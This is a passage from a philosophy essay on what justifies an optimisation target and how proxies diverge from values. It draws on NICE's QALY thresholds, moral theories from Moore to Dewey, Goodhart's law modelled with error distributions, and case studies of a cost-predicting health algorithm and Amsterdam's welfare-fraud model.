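Here the sufficiency view seems right. If someone asks why a team has the trophy, "they scored more" is a complete answer. Rawls explained why in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. If a baseball batter, who gets three strikes, asked for a fourth on the grounds that it would be best for everyone, people would think he was joking. General arguments about what would be best apply to whether to have the practice, while the rules settle questions within it.

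That question can still come up, and the score doesn't help answer it. Suppose the clinic allocated its two places by having the patients play darts. The highest scorers would undoubtedly have won, but winning at darts would be a terrible reason to give them a nurse. Similarly, a duel could settle who was the better shot, but many people treated it as settling a question of honour.

Votes are more serious, but they have the same structure. Suppose a hundred people rank three candidates.

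| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ahmed | Baker | Clark |
| 35 | Clark | Baker | Ahmed |
| 25 | Baker | Clark | Ahmed |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Ahmed is elected with 40. If the top two go to a run-off, Baker drops out and Clark beats Ahmed by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each rival head to head, Baker wins, by 60 to 40 against Ahmed and 65 to 35 against Clark. Each rule produces a different winner, and under each rule the winner's score is what counts as success, but the ballots can't determine which rule to use.

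Scores of this kind can still have authority. Rawls later used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases in which there is no independent standard for the right result, so any result of a fair procedure is fair. The winner of a fair bet, for example, is entitled to the money because the bet was fair and everyone agreed to it. People who defend elections usually appeal to a similar feature of the procedure, such as giving each citizen an equal say. In these cases the score does justify the outcome, but only because there are reasons to favour the procedure.

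### The quality-adjusted life year

A society might also openly adopt a measure it knows is imperfect as its standard, because it needs some way to treat similar cases alike. For example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or a longer time in worse health.

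As NICE (2026) explains in a consultation document, the calculation starts with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A mathematical model then converts the answers into a utility, on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is perfect health. The model, called a value set, comes from surveys that ask members of the public to choose between states of health. In one common method, researchers ask how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years with some condition. Someone who answers eight has valued life with that condition at 0.8. (Another method uses a gamble between perfect health and death, just like the one that gave u(B) = 0.7.)

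Suppose a new drug gives patients four years at a utility of 0.75, or 3 QALYs, while the existing treatment gives them three years at 0.6, or 1.8 QALYs. If the drug costs £36,000 more per patient, the health service would pay £30,000 for each of the 1.2 extra QALYs, ignoring the discounting of future costs and benefits. NICE compares this figure with a threshold, currently £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

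NICE does not treat all QALYs as equally valuable. Its committees multiply the QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7 if a condition is severe enough. The smaller multiplier would bring the drug in the example down to £25,000 per QALY. The threshold for treatments of ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. If NICE thought QALYs were the value itself, it would have no reason to make these adjustments.

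NICE is also changing how it calculates QALYs. The old value set used preferences that researchers collected in the early 1990s. NICE confirmed in August that it would adopt a new one, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) by the ABPI, the trade body for the British pharmaceutical industry. When researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with the new set, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine, psoriasis and alopecia, without extending life. At that median, a migraine drug that used to cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost £31,800 per QALY, though it relieves as much pain as before.

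NICE defends the new value set as a more accurate picture of what matters to people. That may well be true, but it counts against the idea that the QALY is the value itself, because a measure can become more accurate only if it measures something other than itself. If football's governing bodies decided that a long-range goal counts double, they would be changing how matches are won, not measuring more accurately who had been winning. The QALY is a proxy for what the public would prefer, which may itself be a proxy for what is good for patients.

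Perhaps, then, the standard gets its authority from the way society adopted it. We can test this against the threshold's recent history. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 for more than twenty years. In December 2025 the British government announced a pharmaceutical trade deal with the United States, and Baroness Merron, a health minister, told Parliament that the higher threshold was part of it (Merron (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*). NICE said it could not raise the threshold until the health secretary directed it to, and the health secretary did not yet have the power to give that direction.

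The government therefore proposed to give ministers the power to direct NICE on its threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises 203 responses to a five-week consultation. Of these, 76% opposed a plan to free NICE from its duty to consult on changes that followed from a minister's direction, and many objected to ministers having the power at all. The government went ahead, calling the threshold "a matter of public policy" about how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. It argued that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the elected government. The new threshold took effect in April 2026. NICE agrees that the government should decide how much to spend on health in a tax-funded service.

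NICE described the aim of raising the threshold as supporting the life sciences sector and the wider economy. Nobody raised it because they had discovered that a year of healthy life was worth £5,000 more than they used to think. NICE's committees have to use the new figure because ministers had the legal power to set it. Whether ministers used that power well is a separate and fiercely debated question.

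If the only aim were to produce as many QALYs as possible, the right threshold would be a matter of fact. It would be whatever the health service pays for a QALY elsewhere, because a new drug above that price takes away more health than it provides. The government's impact assessments put that price at £15,000, according to *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, which defends the deal. At that rate, a new drug costing £30,000 per QALY loses two QALYs elsewhere for each one it gains.

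Cross, Claxton and Hill apply this reasoning to the deal as a whole, which also reduces the rebates that drug companies pay. They estimate that without extra funding the deal will divert about £45 billion from other care by 2036, which could lead to 229,000 deaths (BMJ Group, 2026). The article defending the deal replies that this estimate assigns no value to the health gains from the new medicines, that the cost of a QALY elsewhere is uncertain, and that governments may legitimately weigh health against economic growth and industrial strategy. If that last point is correct, even the most thorough count of QALYs would not settle where the threshold should be, though the critics may still be right that the deal is a bad one.

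Adopting a standard in public still has advantages. Drug companies and patients can check the calculations, and a committee can't quietly use a different figure for a treatment it dislikes. These advantages are weaker if the reasons for the standard are secret. The government has not published its full assessment of the UK-US pharma deal, and in September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate (pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026)).

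### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) seems to rule out identifying value with any measurable quantity. If "good" simply meant having some measurable property, such as producing the most pleasure, then asking whether something that produces the most pleasure is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But it is a sensible question, and people disagree about it. Moore concluded that goodness is not identical to producing pleasure or to any other natural property.

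The argument applies to metrics. Someone can understand exactly how NICE calculates a QALY, agree that an option produces the most QALYs, and still wonder whether it is the best option. The same is true of healthy months, utility and votes. Moore accepted maximisation, since he thought that the right act is the one that produces the most good, but he objected to defining "good" as a quantity that an observer could measure.

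The standard reply to Moore is that two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. An ancient Greek could have doubted that water was H₂O without misunderstanding the Greek word for water, yet water is H₂O. In the same way, goodness might be identical to happiness even though competent speakers can doubt it. This reply seems to work against Moore's argument as he stated it, because the openness of a question is evidence about what words mean, not about what things are.

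Some philosophers think the comparison with water fails. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a distant planet whose inhabitants use the word "good" much as we do, to guide their choices and to praise people, but apply it to a different natural property. If "good" worked like "water", they would just be talking about something else, as they would be if they used "water" for a liquid other than H₂O. But it seems more natural to say that they disagree with us about what is good. If so, no natural property fixes what "good" refers to in the way H₂O does for "water". Those who identify goodness with a natural property can reply that our sense of what counts as a disagreement is unreliable here, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

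Even if the reply to Moore succeeds, it shows only that some quantity could be identical to goodness, not that any particular one is. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, such as what it breaks down into, and anyone who identifies goodness with a metric needs evidence too. The number a program maximises is a poor candidate in any case, because it is only a measurement. Physicists can identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its moving molecules, but not with the reading on a thermometer, which may be broken. Likewise, goodness might be happiness, but it could not be a score on a happiness questionnaire.

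An identity also has no exceptions. If goodness just is the number of healthy months gained, two options that gain the same number must be equally good. In the clinic, A and B would gain seven months between them, and so would C and D, so on this view the clinic might as well choose between the pairs at random. Anyone who thinks it should prefer C and D, because C has the most uncontrolled conditions, must deny that the months are the value itself.

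## If a metric needs a ground, where could the ground lie?

A defender of metrics can demand a ground for the critics' values too. Critics ask the clinic why high bills matter and tell it to seek healthy months instead. The director can then ask why healthy months matter and, if the answer is that illness is painful, why pain matters, and so on. Anyone can ask this question about any value, so if it disqualifies predicted cost, it seems to disqualify every other value too.

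Philosophers call this the regress of justification. Each answer can itself be questioned, so the series can only stop at something with no further reason behind it, circle back to something already said, or go on forever. Sceptics since ancient times have argued that none of these justifies anything, because stopping is arbitrary, a circular argument assumes what it was meant to prove, and an endless series never completes the justification.

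In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a 1751 book, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but it would be absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. Hume concludes that the series must stop, because one thing can't always be a reason for wanting another. He also rejects circular reasoning, asking "Is not this fine reasoning?" of an imagined opponent who says that acts are right when they agree with a rule, and that reason discovers the rule by examining the moral relations of acts.

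He seems to be right about endless series, at least where reasons pass from ends to means. If each end is valuable only because it leads to the next, nothing in the series has value of its own to pass on. Small circles of reasons are no better. A clinic could say that it picks expensive patients because they are the neediest, and that the neediest patients are the ones who cost most. It could defend choosing patients by an irrelevant measure, such as shoe size, in the same way.

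If the series of reasons can stop somewhere, it still doesn't stop at bills. The director could say that she values high bills for their own sake, but she doesn't believe it. When someone asks her why bills matter, she talks about illness. A proxy always matters because of something other than itself. Where reasons end is a real puzzle, but that doesn't make bills as good a stopping point as pain.

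Even if every series of reasons stops somewhere, they need not all stop at the same place, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. Hume thinks that virtue, as well as pleasure, is desirable on its own account. So even a perfect measure of one ultimate end might leave out others.

### What people want

Desire-based views descend from Hume, who holds that an ultimate end is desirable "because of its immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". In his view, reason can tell us what an act will lead to, but if we were indifferent to the result, we would be indifferent to the act. To show that facts alone don't make anything wrong, he describes a young tree that outgrows and kills its parent. The tree stands in the same relation to its parent as Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the tree. The obvious objection is that Nero knew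 what he was doing. Hume could answer that this is one more fact, and that condemning Nero for it still takes a feeling.

The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) uses the term "subjective motivational set" for everything that can move a person, including desires, loyalties, projects and habits of judgement. These motives need not be selfish. In his view, people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Deliberation can involve much more than finding means to an end. People also fit several aims into one day, weigh conflicting aims, and imagine an outcome vividly enough to stop wanting it.

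Williams calls such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to people whatever their motives were, and he argues that there are none. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reason for acting must be capable of being somebody's reason, and so of explaining what they do.
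2. An external reason would hold whatever Owen wanted, so it could not explain his joining the army unless he came to believe in it.
3. It isn't enough for his family's speeches to stir him into believing in it. He has to reach the belief by deliberating correctly.
4. Correct deliberation starts from motives he already has. If it could lead him from those to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has no way to reach the belief correctly.

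The philosopher John McDowell rejected step 3. He argued that something like a conversion can bring people to see a reason that was there all along, without their reasoning their way to it. Williams admits that no sharp line divides rational thought from inspiration and conversion, but he takes this to show only that it is often vague what internal reasons a person has.

Williams also holds that a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think the act would satisfy it. If the director wants expensive patients only because she wrongly believes they would gain the most healthy months, her desire gives her no reason to choose A and B.

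The harder problem is whose wants count when a decision affects someone else. If the director cares only about her budget, and no amount of deliberation would change that, then on Williams's view C's illness gives her no reason to act. Williams thinks it may be sensible for C to call her cruel or selfish, but that it would be bluff to call her irrational.

The clinic could count the patients' wants instead of the director's, but the director can then ask why she should heed them. If the reason is that she cares about her patients, it again depends on her own wants and would disappear if she stopped caring. If the patients' wants matter whether or not she cares, she has the kind of reason that Williams says nobody has. Hume relies on "a feeling for the happiness of mankind", which most people probably have to some degree, but C may reasonably want something firmer.

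Preferences can also be a poor guide even when everyone's are counted. Tasioulas (2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*) criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for assuming that the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences. On that assumption, if enough Roman spectators enjoyed watching lions eat a few Christians, their preferences could outweigh the Christians' preference to stay alive. Tasioulas adds that preferences may be prejudiced or misinformed, or may have adapted to oppression. Williams's rule about false beliefs helps with misinformed preferences. It doesn't obviously help a patient who has been ill so long that she no longer hopes for much, and so wants a place less than a healthier patient does.

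### Ends worth pursuing whatever anyone wants

Value realists agree with Hume that something must be desirable on its own account, but they deny that our feelings make it so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists hold that facts about what we have reason to do exist independently of our deliberations. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon are prominent defenders. Some realists think these facts are of a special kind, while others think they are ultimately facts that science could study.

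Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake and knows that the agony will hurt just as much. If reasons came only from his present desires, he would have good reason to choose the agony, which seems absurd. A defender of desire-based views can reply that nobody like this exists, and that our reactions to someone so strange aren't good evidence. But the director who cares only about her budget isn't strange, and many people have the same reaction to her.

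For the clinic, realism means that relieving C's illness can be worth doing even if the director has no interest in it and C has given up hope. On this view, if C says that the director is ignoring a reason, that may be literally true.

Realism is less helpful in choosing an objective. Someone who wants to maximise healthy months and someone who wants to put the sickest first can each say that the facts are on their side, and no observation will settle who is right. Realists often compare ethics to mathematics, where people also discover truths by thinking, but mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof.

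Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a different difficulty, which is that knowing facts of this kind might not settle what to do. If the director learned that C had the strongest claim to a place, she could still wonder whether to be guided by such facts, a doubt much like Moore's open question. Realists can reply that it makes no sense for her to ask for a reason to do what she already knows she has most reason to do.

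Non-cognitivists think that a person who says the clinic ought to choose C is expressing an attitude, such as a plan, rather than reporting a fact. Clarke-Doane thinks that only some of them avoid the problem, namely those who say that asking what one ought to do is the same as asking what to do. But according to the encyclopedia, if judging that one ought to do something is much the same as intending to do it, it is hard to explain how people can fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. For example, the director might sincerely think that she ought to choose C and still put it off.

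### The worth of the person who chooses

Korsgaard, following Kant, looks for a stopping point for justification that nobody who acts can reject. Her view is a form of constructivism, on which values come from what people commit themselves to whenever they choose anything, and are neither facts we discover nor mere feelings.

Korsgaard starts from the claim that people see the ends they choose as good. When they ask what makes an end good, they find that its goodness depends on something else, which depends on something else again, and they never reach anything that is good unconditionally. Yet they go on choosing ends and treating them as good. Korsgaard infers that they must be assuming that rational choice itself makes its object good. If so, they must value their own capacity to choose rationally, and she argues elsewhere that this commits them to valuing the same capacity in everyone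 else.

So healthy months matter because patients have lives of their own to lead, and illness gets in the way. A clinic that accepted this would ask patients what they hoped to get from the programme and would not pick people merely for the income they brought in. But Korsgaard's argument gives little basis for deciding between B and C, since both can choose and have equal worth.

G. A. Cohen objected with the case of a Mafioso who is wholly committed to killing someone. If willing an end makes it good, his end seems good too. Korsgaard answers that a rational will has to act on principles it could will as laws for everyone, and the Mafioso's principle fails this test. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012) objects that this answer builds the moral law into the idea of willing an end. Kant thought that willing the means followed from that idea, but not that the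 moral law did. If all willing already included the moral law, morality would lose its independent authority to criticise people who are merely good at getting what they want. Kant's view may suit critics of optimisation better, since a very efficient clinic can still have a bad aim.

David Enoch extends the regress by asking why anyone should care about being an agent. Someone could be content to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent without accepting an agent's commitments. Korsgaard's defenders reply that anyone who seriously asks what to do is already an agent. This may be true, but showing that a commitment is impossible to avoid doesn't show that it is worth having.

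### Fitting principles and judgements together

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed justifying principles by how well they fit with people's judgements, rather than by tracing them back to a single stopping point. People start from their considered judgements, the ones they hold confidently, calmly and without a personal stake in the matter, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and continue until everything fits. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

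Suppose the clinic's staff are confident that running up bills gives nobody a claim to a place. They are also confident that if two choices would gain equally many healthy months, the clinic should choose the sicker patients. Maximising cost conflicts with the belief about bills. Maximising months conflicts with the belief about sicker patients, because it leaves A and B tied with C and D. The staff therefore change the objective, adding *w* months for each uncontrolled condition:

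score = healthy months + *w* × uncontrolled conditions

| Value of *w* | A and B | B and D | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **11** | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | **15** | 14 |
| 2 | 13 | 19 | **21** |

Any *w* above zero puts C and D ahead of A and B, as the staff wanted. But *w* also affects which pair comes top. B and D would gain four more months than C and D, but C and D have three more conditions between them, so the two pairs tie when 3*w* = 4, or *w* = 4/3. If the staff set *w* at 2 just to break the original tie, the clinic gives C two months instead of giving B six. They may decide that this is right, given how ill C is, and revise their view about B, or they may decide that *w* is too high. Either way, the ground of the objective is how well it fits their other beliefs on reflection.

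This is still circular, but much less so than defining need by cost and then using cost to find the needy. The staff held their judgements before they wrote down the formula, and the two could have conflicted. Their agreement is therefore some evidence for both, like agreement between witnesses who haven't spoken to each other. But such agreement counts for little unless each source is at least somewhat reliable, and the method doesn't show that our moral judgements are. Staff who disliked smokers could reach an equilibrium in which smokers came last. Norman Daniels and others ask people to test their views against rival moral theories and relevant facts as well, which makes such a result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

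Millgram also doubts the method's reach in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, arguing that it is available only locally and that we can't count on pressure towards equilibrium to change theories throughout philosophy, let alone elsewhere. A clinic might settle its own criteria this way and still disagree with a nearby hospital.

### Ends that change along the way

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey argued that people form their ends in the course of acting, rather than settling them first, on whatever ground, and then looking for means. He replaced fixed ends with "ends-in-view", results that people foresee and use to guide what they are doing now. In his example, people shot first, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. Likewise, a port is where a sailor's present course ends and where the next activity begins.

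On this account the clinic's objective is a target that its staff set to help them work better, and they should move it if it stops helping. Dewey agreed that only ends can justify means, but he insisted on counting all the results of an act. Someone absorbed in one good result can lose sight of the bad ones, just as a finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain. He thought people often do this half on purpose. Treating a single end as complete in itself puts a "pseudo-stamp of moral justification" on success, whatever harm it does. An organisation that reports one number can go wrong in this way.

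The usual objection is the regress again. If everything is a means to something further, what makes any of it valuable? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains Dewey's reply with the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but it is narrow, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Getting to the lake now seems less attractive, and she could not have known what the trip was worth until she knew what it involved.

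A critic can say that this shows less than Dewey thought, because the woman cared about not breaking a leg or meeting a bear before she set out, so her plan changed but her values stayed the same. Dewey conceded that deliberation always rests on some things that people simply hold dear at the time. He added that they can examine these on another occasion, so on his view the regress does stop, but no stopping point is permanent.

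The encyclopedia has a better example for him. A man who normally cares more about price and durability than about style is buying a suit for job interviews. He can't work out from his usual priorities how much style should count here, so he has to look at the suits and think about the interviews. The clinic's staff were in the same position with *w*. They could not set it sensibly until they saw which patients it would select.

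Other philosophers reached a similar view through Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward the end" and not about the end itself. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that this phrase covers both means that bring about a separate end, as a cloak keeps out the cold, and constituents, whose existence counts as wholly or partly achieving the end. Working out the constituents of an end means working out what the end is. Aurel Kolnai stated the idea most boldly in the title of his paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, replies that Aristotle meant what he wrote, because he believed that nature sets our ends and that we deliberate only about what is in our power. This dispute is about how to read Aristotle, and even on Cammack's reading, Aristotle leaves room for other kinds of reflection on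 ends.

People do seem to reason in this way. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s on which public bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs. It promised passengers a programmable seat that would take them to their destination without stops or changes, but nobody could order parts for it until someone had decided exactly what to build. In Sylvan's example from *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, someone who means to respect a housemate's privacy decides to knock and wait for an answer. Knocking is what respecting privacy amounts to in that situation, rather than a means of producing respect.

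The clinic's purpose was to use its places where they would do good, which doesn't specify what counts as good. When the staff choose healthy months as a measure, they help to specify that purpose, because a month of health is part of the good they hope to do. Predicted cost can only stand in for the purpose, since nobody thinks that a high bill is part of helping a patient. Some quantities could do either. A count of uncontrolled conditions might be a rough guide to who would benefit, or it might be part of what the staff mean by need. In the second case, choosing the count is part of deciding what is worth doing, and that choice needs its own defence.

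Richardson's *Rational Deliberation of Ends* answers the worry that people may specify a vague end arbitrarily by appealing to the other ends that bear on the choice. "Do good" could mean almost anything on its own, but its specification has to fit the clinic's other aims, such as treating people fairly and keeping their trust. This resembles Rawls's method and has the same weakness, because a specification that fits bad aims will be bad.

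If the specification view is right, optimisation can do more than the refinement view allows. Suppose the clinic maximises healthy months every year for five years. C would gain two months from a place, but each year there are newcomers who would gain five or six, so C never gets one. The staff had not imagined that doing the most good would mean leaving the same sick woman waiting indefinitely. They decide that it doesn't mean that, and reserve a place for whoever has waited longest. They could see what the objective implied because the program followed it exactly. A nurse choosing by instinct might have let C in after a year or two, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

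The staff, not the program, justified the new goal by judging that the old one had left out something that mattered. But they could not have judged this as well without the program's results, so a calculation that took the old goal as given became part of the case for a better one.

Ends can also change for worse reasons. A clinic that has maximised predicted cost for five years may come to see a high-cost list as success simply because it has learned to produce one. Its staff, like the others, would have changed their end after seeing results. But they can point only to the high bills they have come to value, while the staff who reserved a place can point to C, whose long wait would have troubled them at the start if they had foreseen it.

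## What does optimisation do when the proxy and the value differ?

Suppose the clinic's staff have agreed to prioritise patients by need. Their program still has to use numbers to represent need, and those numbers can be wrong in two ways. A nurse who counts uncontrolled conditions from hurried notes will miss some and count others twice, so her count is an inaccurate measure of need. The billing office knows exactly what each patient cost last year, but its records measure cost rather than need. Laufer and colleagues treat mismeasurement and misspecified values as separate problems, and more careful measurement fixes only the first.

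### Why the top score disappoints

Take the nurse's count first. Write the proxy as the value plus an error:

P = V + E

Here V is a patient's real need and E is the nurse's mistake. Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. So an average patient has a need of 0, and a need of 3 is very rare.

A patient scores 3. V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so there is no reason to expect one to have contributed more than the other. Their expected contributions are equal and must add up to 3, so her expected need is 1.5. The general formula for a patient who scores *p* is:

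expected V = *p* × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of E)

She is very probably needier than average, but there is only about a 2% chance that her actual need is 3 or more. If the clinic chooses her over a patient who scores 2, there is a 69% chance that it has picked the needier patient.

The effect grows as the clinic searches more patients for the highest score.

| Patients searched | Expected top score | Expected need of the top scorer | Expected need of the neediest patient |
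|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The top score overstates that person's need, and the harder the clinic searches, the larger the overstatement. But the top scorer's actual need also rises, and it is always about 71% of what a perfect measure would have found. To correct the overstatement, the clinic should halve every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. So in this model, a defender of optimisation can admit that the proxy is full of errors and still say that the top scorer is the best choice on the evidence.

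This stops being true if the nurse measures some patients more carefully than others. Suppose one patient scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected needs are 1.5 and 2, so the clinic should choose the patient with the lower score.

More careful counting helps everyone. If four nurses count independently, the variance of the error in their average falls to a quarter of that for a single count, and a patient whose average count is 3 has an expected need of 2.4. With a hundred nurses, the expected need would be 2.97.

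Suppose the clinic instead uses bills, measured on the same kind of scale as need, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A patient whose bills come to 3 then has an expected need of 1.5, just like the patient with the nurse's single count. But rechecking her invoices would not change this estimate, because the bills were already accurate. The clinic can't tell from the correlation alone whether its proxy is a noisy measure of need or an accurate measure of something else.

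### When a higher score is bad news

Optimisation does well in the model so far because large errors are so rare. If the errors have heavier tails but the same variance of 1, most are smaller than before and a few are enormous. A misplaced decimal point or a mix-up between two patients' records could produce an enormous error. The last column below uses a standard heavy-tailed curve, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance.

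| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is if anything the better guide to value. Beyond that, average value falls as the score rises, and an option scoring 10 is worth less on average than one scoring 1.

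To see why, compare two ways of scoring 6: a value of 3 with an error of 3, or a value of 0 with an error of 6. With normal errors, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely. With heavy-tailed errors, the average option with a huge error is more than six times as likely as the even split. As scores rise further, the expected value of the option sinks back towards the average for all options. (If the tails of the errors shrink exponentially, which is somewhere between these two cases, the expected value levels off instead.)

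Someone who knew the errors were like this would choose an option scoring 3 over one scoring 6. A program that maximises the proxy would choose the 6, and the more options it searches, the more likely it is to find one of the enormous errors. Moderate optimisation might do a lot of good here, while extreme optimisation of the same objective does hardly any.

The result reverses if the value has the heavy tails and the errors are normal: an option scoring 6 then has an expected value of 5.23. Choosing the highest-scoring option works very well when a few options are vastly better than the rest and the measure is never wildly wrong.

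These calculations are one way to understand Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the heavy-tailed model, nobody cheats and the measure is as good as ever across all the options. It is a bad guide only to the few that a maximiser picks.

People can also react to the target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use Goodhart's law in this sense in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their stock example is a colonial government in India that offered a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. They also mention job applicants who fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement because they know software will read them. In these cases, optimising the proxy changes its errors, and the errors favour people who know how to game it. Reading the CVs more carefully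 won't help much, because the words really are in them.

### Predicting bills to find the sick

The best-known case of a wrong target is a real version of the clinic's problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine such systems, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical records.

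The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its care programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015.

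The algorithm forecast spending, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost almost the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

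The reason was that less money was spent on Black patients who were equally ill. For a given number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis. The study suggests several explanations, including difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that spending is low by definition when people can't get treatment.

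Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". So a better forecast of costs would not have closed the gap, and leaving race out of the inputs had not prevented it. Cost and need are highly correlated, which made cost look like a reasonable measure of need. But the difference between them consistently disadvantaged the same people, so it did not cancel out over many patients as random noise would.

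To estimate the size of the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These replacements raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team then trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each predicted. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

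| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm predicts its own target best, but none does very badly at predicting the others. The choice between them nearly doubled the Black share of the group, though by the usual standards of accuracy it might have seemed a technical detail. The 46.5% figure probably overstates what a new target could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict.

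Cost was a defensible choice, because saving money was one aim of these programmes and the patients with the highest future bills might well offer the largest savings. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget had reason to prefer avoidable cost to total cost.

All three targets also leave out how much a patient would benefit. Hospitals assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most. This assumption is convenient, because need is much easier to predict than benefit, but the North Carolina programme's experience casts doubt on it.

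The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to improve on this in a later version.

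Wang and colleagues identify the product as ImpactPro, made by Optum. In 2023 they listed it among eight systems still in use and gave healthcare costs as its target. But they relied on the 2019 study for this, so their list does not show whether Optum ever changed the target.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The American algorithm predicted the wrong thing well, but Amsterdam had trouble with both the target and the prediction. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to send to its investigators, who can demand bank statements and turn up at people's homes. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases.

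Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model was therefore learning to predict how officials had judged earlier applicants. Those judgements were a proxy for whether an application contained serious errors, which is different from whether anybody had committed fraud.

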